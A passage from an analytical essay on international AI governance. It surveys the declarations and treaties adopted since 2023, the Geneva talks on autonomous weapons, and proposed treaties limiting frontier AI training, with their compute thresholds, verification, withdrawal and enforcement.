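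Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a different kind of competition. It can also show what not to copy, as the Baruch Plan does, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses are reasonable, but her review is not a neutral test of them because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. She left out those that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case in enough depth. Most of the researchers she reviewed had therefore already decided that the comparison was worth making.

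People can also pick the history that suits their conclusion. Harding chose a treaty that has lasted, while Dodge and Hochberg chose the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations. Comparing several successes and failures reduces this problem, but too few cases exist to measure how much each condition matters. Most of these cases also concern weapons, which states can give up without losing much of use in peacetime.

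Some features of AI have no good precedent in either field. Inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation, but chips give off no such signal. A state that put a bomb in orbit could bring it down, but nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copied it. A limit on AI might therefore have to work before the first release, whereas arms control usually leaves some time to respond after someone discovers a violation.

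## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Governments have made many joint commitments on AI since 2023, but none limits how powerful a system the United States or China may build. The main ones compare as follows on the features that distinguished the space agreements from one another.

| Commitment | Binding? | Who is inside | What it limits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | No | Varies from summit to summit | Nothing specific | Nobody |
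| American-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | Nothing specific; describes good practice | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify | Open to all regions; the United States has signed, China has not | Uses of AI that threaten human rights, with an exemption for national security | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties |
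| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | No | All UN members | Nothing | The panel assesses evidence, not states |
| US–China understandings, 2024 and 2026 | No | The two leading AI powers | AI control of nuclear weapons, and perhaps of other military decisions | Nobody |
| White House Accord, 2026 | No | American companies and one government | Companies' internal controls | Auditors hired by the companies |
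| Talks on autonomous weapons, since 2013 | Undecided | 128 states | Undecided | Undecided |

### Summits, a treaty and a UN panel

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both the United States and China signed. The governments promised to study the risks together, but they did not promise to refrain from building anything.

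Companies made the most specific promise. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them agreed to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company sets its own level, and nobody can enforce the promise.

In February 2025, China signed the declaration of the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China again both endorsed a declaration. Governments can refuse one declaration and endorse the next because the texts require so little that neither choice changes what they do.

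The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use, so a state could comply fully while racing to build superintelligence.

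In 2025 UN members agreed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence but do not prescribe policy, and governments discuss AI at a separate yearly dialogue. Both deal only with non-military AI. A trusted assessment could still make it easier to agree on limits later, since rivals are less likely to accept a ban when they disagree about the danger. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it may not accept their findings.

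### The White House Accord

President Trump and American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord consists of voluntary commitments by companies to one government, so it is not an agreement between states. Despite its name, it is also not about artificial superintelligence. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November.

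Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps will require some money and effort from the companies, but they do not limit what anyone may build, and Chinese companies have made no matching promise. The audits might eventually help with a treaty, because the American government would have to know what its companies were doing before it could answer to other countries for them.

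### The United States and China

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the agreement. Neither was known to want AI to make that decision, so the promise required about as little sacrifice as the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could let one government ask about an alarming event before assuming the other had caused it on purpose, but it does not restrict what either side builds.

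Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the accounts of what they agreed differ:

- **Trump** said that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.
- **China's official account** was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- **Scott Bessent**, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

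The three accounts are consistent, but only Bessent's describes a rule that could restrict an army. Voice of America did not find the rule in any written statement released after the talks. As Bessent described it, the rule could require a person to approve every strike or only to switch the weapon on. Diplomats in Geneva have been arguing over that difference for years.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

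An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2013 Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council, asked states to suspend the development, testing and use of such weapons until they had discussed them. Governments preferred to hold that discussion under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which they had added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. The convention's 128 parties make decisions by consensus.

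A ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2013 would have come well before they were common. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) finds it still unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has killed anyone, although UN reports mention a possible case in Libya in 2020. It also finds that human oversight of some weapons is shrinking, most visibly in Ukraine. Governments have therefore lost part of their chance to act early while discussing the issue.

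Much of the discussion was about definitions. Bruun and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the rules should cover all weapons that select and attack targets, or only those that also identify them. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the narrower definition, partly because the wider one might include guided missiles. States also disagreed about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan held that the existing laws of war already require such control. The United States regarded it as useful guidance, so in its view a treaty requiring it would create a new obligation.

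An expert group adopted a list of possible elements for an agreement on 4 September 2026. In its last week of work, the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, as Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported from Geneva. The contents appear in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Armies should:

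- keep the weapons under a responsible human command;
- limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack;
- be able to switch the weapons off where feasible;
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

The list leaves out attacks in which a person chooses the specific target and the moment to strike. This distinction is sensible in principle but hard to enforce, because the wreckage looks the same whether a person or a program made the choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict, and complained that the group had only restated general principles.

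On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Two years earlier, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed a similar resolution.

### The decision of 21 November

The convention's parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do next. They had three main proposals. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) attributes one of them to Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees.

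| | Document | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| What the conference decided | An "instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

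About 100 countries wanted binding rules on AI weapons, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Magnus Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes how they gave way in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). On the final Friday of the talks, the draft provided for a "framework protocol". Negotiators changed this to a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

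The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which was only to list elements. The experts must now write the document itself and recommend whether it should be binding. They first meet in March 2027. They too work by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028.

The two governments want slightly different things. The United States argues that a non-binding text is easier to revise as technology changes, and that states can apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argues that autonomy can make attacks safer for civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Russia considers existing law sufficient, and Creutz describes Russia as opposed to any regulation, binding or not. Russia accepted the mandate of 21 November only after any promise of new limits was removed from the text. China says it could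 support a binding treaty when "conditions are mature", but it continues to develop the weapons.

These positions make sense if the weapons are valuable. An autonomous drone can keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, and it can react faster than a remote pilot. In February 2026 the Pentagon ended its work with Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A government that gives up a leading supplier over such a restriction is unlikely to accept it in a treaty without getting a lot in return.

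### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a ban have other ways to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties, at least 65, call a negotiating conference. The General Assembly can also start talks by majority vote. Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

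Any of these could produce a treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and China probably would not join it. 日本時事新聞 objects that such a treaty would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The landmine treaty shows that this worry is realistic. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Still, for decades the treaty led most of the world's armies to give up a weapon they had used. A treaty without the major powers can therefore restrain many of its members, but it restrains them least when they face a well-armed outsider.

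### Compared with the Accords and the resolutions of 1963

The declaration on military AI most resembles the Artemis Accords. The United States drafted it and opened it to other states, joining creates no legal duty, and China and Russia stayed out. But it lacks the Accords' main attraction, since endorsing it doesn't give a country a place in anything like a lunar programme. The summit declarations have gained China's support, which the Accords never did, by avoiding any statement as definite as the Accords' sentence on mining. The United States could make AI commitments more attractive by offering signatories access to chips or advanced models, but countries would then have a reason to sign even if they didn't intend to comply.

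A binding treaty followed the UN's 1963 resolutions on space within four years. Those resolutions specified what states should not do and had the support of both superpowers, advantages that the AI commitments mostly lack. The resolution on autonomous weapons had 163 governments in favour, but the leading military powers opposed it or abstained.

The closest match to 1963 is the American and Chinese promise on nuclear weapons. It covers a specific act, and both leading AI powers have publicly accepted it. The other nuclear powers could probably turn it into a treaty without giving up anything they want. But the software in a nuclear command system is among a state's best-kept secrets, so outsiders could not check whether the state was complying.

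## Proposed treaties to limit advanced AI

Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would limit how powerful an AI system may be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals that describe verification or enforcement in detail. Proposals range from a halt that could last decades to audits of the largest models.

### The draft ban on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty, article by article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

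Article I forbids parties to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence "by any means" and makes them prevent it within their borders. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build one. The limits count the arithmetic operations in a training run:

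- **Up to 10²² operations.** Developers need no permission.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴.** Developers must submit their code and data, use only approved techniques and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Above 10²⁴.** The treaty bans the run.
- **Further training of models that already exist.** The ban starts lower, at 10²³.

Unlike the 1868 weight limit on exploding bullets, these numerical limits can change. A general ban also applies, and a technical body can propose new limits. In an emergency, its director can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

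Accepting these limits would mean giving up a lot, because companies already exceed them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Companies could keep selling their existing models but could not train better general-purpose ones. The technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade leaders. In the earlier worked examples, a shared danger of that size could make both rivals prefer a ban, but only if both believed the danger was real.

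They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country might catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. The draft therefore starts with an Executive Council of those two countries, which decides by consensus, and then seeks to bring in all the others.

### How to count a training run

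A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one simple calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses. One way to estimate it is to multiply together the number of chips, each chip's speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice and the length of the run.

Scher and colleagues apply this to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025:

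1. One H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision number format that suits AI.
2. Sixteen can do 3.17 × 10¹⁶.
3. At half of full speed, which is realistic but optimistic, they do 1.58 × 10¹⁶.
4. Reaching 10²² operations takes 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶), or about 632,000 seconds, which is 7.3 days.
5. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or two years.

This is why the draft sets its limit on unmonitored computing at the equivalent of 16 H100s. The owner of a larger cluster would have to place it in a declared facility within 120 days. The times for larger clusters come from the same arithmetic and assume that the chips work together equally well. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily governments could find a data centre of each size.

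| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Can governments find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Quite difficult |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Perhaps difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in less than two weeks, but it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their training. The low limit therefore gives other governments time to find a small secret project before it builds anything very powerful.

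That margin would shrink if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. After two and a half years, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to be one chip instead of 16 to give the same protection.

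### What inspectors could and could not see

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own supply chain is a growing exception. To find chips already in use, governments would need sales records, electricity data, interviews and, for suspected smuggling, the police.

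Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips, which would let a company serve its customers but make large training runs impractical. They could also measure power use and rerun samples of the work a company had declared.

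Most of this needs people on site. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that reliably report their own use even if a government tampers with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. A small group of engineers is working on such tools, according to *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* in Time (Perrigo, 2026).

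Inspectors in a data centre might also learn military or commercial secrets, so the draft allows fewer foreign visits and more automated checks at sensitive sites. This would make the treaty easier to accept, but a state that wanted to hide a banned project would probably choose a sensitive site.

A party that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for these vetoes by giving both governments all the data that the technical body collects, which they can compare with their own intelligence.

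The research ban would be the hardest part to check. It covers methods that make training much more efficient, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. The line between permitted and forbidden work is also unclear, since research meant for medicine could improve AI in general. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how to police such a ban, does not settle where to draw it.

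Existing models could also do some of the forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think models were clearly capable of speeding up the path to superintelligence, so their draft focuses on training. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them. AI companies now rely on their models for a growing share of their own research, so a treaty signed today would probably need some monitoring of use from the start.

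Even a well-monitored pause may weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which AI development was paused, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Safety research that both sides match and verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions. The draft treaty addresses the underlying growth in computing power by banning research into more efficient AI chips and letting the Executive Council cap how many chips the world makes each year.

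### Audits instead of a ban

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional AI safety treaty. The treaty would let companies train models of any size, but models above a computation threshold would have to pass audits, and states would have to pause any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Scholefield and colleagues do not suggest a number for the threshold and would leave the choice to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ operations (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold difference among people who all want strict limits.

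| | Draft ban on superintelligence | Conditional AI safety treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if the model and its developer pass audits |
| Who can stop a run | American or Chinese inspectors, or the technical body | Safety institutes decide and states enforce |
| Research | Some methods banned | No ban |
| Computing power | Monitored facilities for all but small clusters | Cloud companies report customers' use; states track chips and allow inspections |
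| International AI laboratory | A possible condition for lifting the limits | Same rules as everyone else |

States would give up much less by joining the conditional treaty, at least at first. But they would have to agree on when a model is too dangerous, and nobody has a reliable test for that. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that a model is safe, while the researcher Luca Righetti wants governments to develop tests that would convince people a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps amateurs make a biological weapon. If governments strictly required proof of safety, they could stop nearly every large model with today's methods, but if they waited for proof of danger, they could act too late.

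Rivals would also have to trust one another's auditors. The most thorough tests require access to a model's inner workings, and a government may give that access only to its own institute. China would then have to accept an American verdict that an American model was safe. Rivals can check the size of a training run more easily than a judgement about risk, so the stricter treaty might be easier to verify even though it is harder to accept.

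### How a limit would end

A ban on nuclear weapons in orbit can last indefinitely because nobody expects such weapons to become safe. Most people who want to limit AI expect development to resume eventually, so a treaty must set out how to decide when. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mainly explain how a dissatisfied state can leave.

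Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit on four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. **Accuracy.** The condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper.
2. **Sovereignty.** A state can leave if its view of AI changes.
3. **Verifiability.** All parties can tell whether the condition holds.
4. **Precedent.** Similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

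The order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. Finke's ratings of five of the conditions are informal judgements:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
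| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| States create a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

No single condition does well on everything, so Finke combines several. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out what safety research and other preparation should come before the limits are relaxed. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before they agreed on specific cuts. Unlike that convention, the AI agreement would impose limits from the first day.

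A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke gives the example of a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when the work began would be free to respond when it finished. About 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

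But a party could also withdraw because it distrusted another party or thought it could win a race to build advanced AI. To guard against this, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable its large computing clusters and chip-making equipment. That would remove most of the advantage of leaving, although a superpower that had decided to race would probably refuse to comply.

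Finke's five-year term may be too long if the treaty limits only computation. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²⁴ operations in five years would match one 243 times as large today. The two-year extension also needs agreement, so a government that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposal and wait for the limit to expire. The Moon Agreement had the opposite problem because it set no deadline for its mining rules.

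### What access to AI could buy

Countries that will never build a frontier model would gain little from a race and give up little in a ban. Their cooperation still matters, because a company could build a secret data centre on their territory or smuggle chips through their ports. A promise of access to AI could persuade them to track chips, admit inspectors and refuse to host banned projects. It would be much less persuasive to the United States or China, which already have the technology.

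The draft ban would let members buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and use them under supervision, while other countries generally could not buy them. Scholefield and colleagues also report a suggestion by Claire Dennis and others that leading countries might share AI willingly because doing so would increase their share of the world market. However, anyone can already download capable open-weight models, so a promise of access would have to include something more, such as computing power, better models or technical help.

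The draft does not say how much of this a member would receive. A government might join expecting to be given a data centre but only be allowed to buy one. Article 11 of the Moon Agreement caused similar trouble by promising equitable sharing without defining it.

Negotiators could avoid this more easily for AI than for the Moon, because existing models and chips have known prices. A treaty could promise each member a set number of chip-hours a year and specify who pays. It could also adapt a safeguard from the 1994 seabed revision, which protected miners who held contracts from later changes in what they owed.

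Sharing the gains from AI that companies built after the limit ended would be harder. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, but they do not specify who would own it or receive its profits. If such a project built a superintelligence, far more would be at stake than in a lunar mine, and the countries in charge would have little reason to accept terms they had not agreed to beforehand.

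### Lessons from earlier dual-use agreements

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, looked for lessons in five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on nuclear arms, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. They concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification, extra influence for the leading powers, protection for secrets, technical staff who can keep up with change, benefits for members and a realistic plan for enforcement.

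The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest warning about verification for the proposed AI treaties. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had joined, ran a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. The West learned the programme's scale from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because it would have exposed companies' secrets and partly because a country that cheated could still have hidden a great deal.

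In Iran, too, someone other than inspectors made the first discovery. An opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA then investigated. These cases support the draft AI treaty's offer of asylum and legal protection to whistleblowers. They also weaken Scher and colleagues' assumption that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, since the Soviet programme employed about ten times as many people as they estimate the top AI companies do.

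Several of the cases have changed since 2024. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last of the START treaties, in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Wasil and colleagues mentioned efforts to bring the United States back into the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Both agreements had serious inspections for years. Inspections can show whether a state is complying, but they do not make governments want to keep an agreement once relations break down.

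Their advice on voting is difficult to follow for the same reason. Consensus let Russia obstruct updates to the Wassenaar export lists, but the United States and China are unlikely to join an AI treaty if other members can outvote them. The draft treaty gives both countries a veto, which makes it easier for them to sign but also makes it harder for other members to use the treaty against either of them.

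### Enforcement

Under the draft, parties are to try sanctions and diplomacy first. If those fail, Article XII lets a party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that never joined. Parties also promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly will deter cheating. They also argue that it will help to prevent abuse, because the article bars annexation and regime change and requires the attacker to explain when it will stop.

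The threat of attack is plausible against a weak country. The cited precedents include the strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, whatever the two governments had promised. Dean Acheson raised a similar objection to the punishments in the Baruch Plan. The draft also justifies early strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many governments would reject that reading if no armed attack was imminent.

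Scher and colleagues mention ways to punish violations without war, which they left out of their proposed treaty. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's large computing clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either method would also let a rival shut down AI that hospitals, banks and armies had come to depend on, so governments might consider these methods more dangerous than inspectors.

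Finke assumes that signatories will have no such switches and that major powers will comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation may have been enough to prevent orbital bombs, which neither superpower much wanted, but it is a weak safeguard when a government thinks a technology could decide who dominates the world.

### Secret projects

Scher and colleagues argue that a state would find it hard to cheat in secret because frontier training needs thousands of costly chips and scarce experts, and several kinds of monitoring would overlap. A state might evade satellites but leave a trail in sales records, or hide its chips but be exposed when an engineer defects. They also accept that the treaty might fail, and that leaders could one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a hidden project and ending the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves.

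This reply is weaker if better methods let developers train AI with fewer chips. Chip controls, the most dependable part of the treaty, therefore rely on the research ban, which is the least dependable part.

### Concentrated power

Critics fear that a government could abuse its new powers to monitor data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards.

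This is a reasonable answer for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close, but it is less persuasive to someone who doubts that, because the surveillance would start immediately and might prevent nothing. It also does little to address power between countries. Under Article XIV, the United States and China could agree between themselves to amend the treaty for every party, while other governments could only make recommendations. The 1982 seabed convention had a similar rule, which governments dropped in 1994 to bring in the industrialised countries. France, Japan and South Korea might object to such a rule in an AI treaty too. The Executive Council could admit them, but each new member would gain a veto over inspections.
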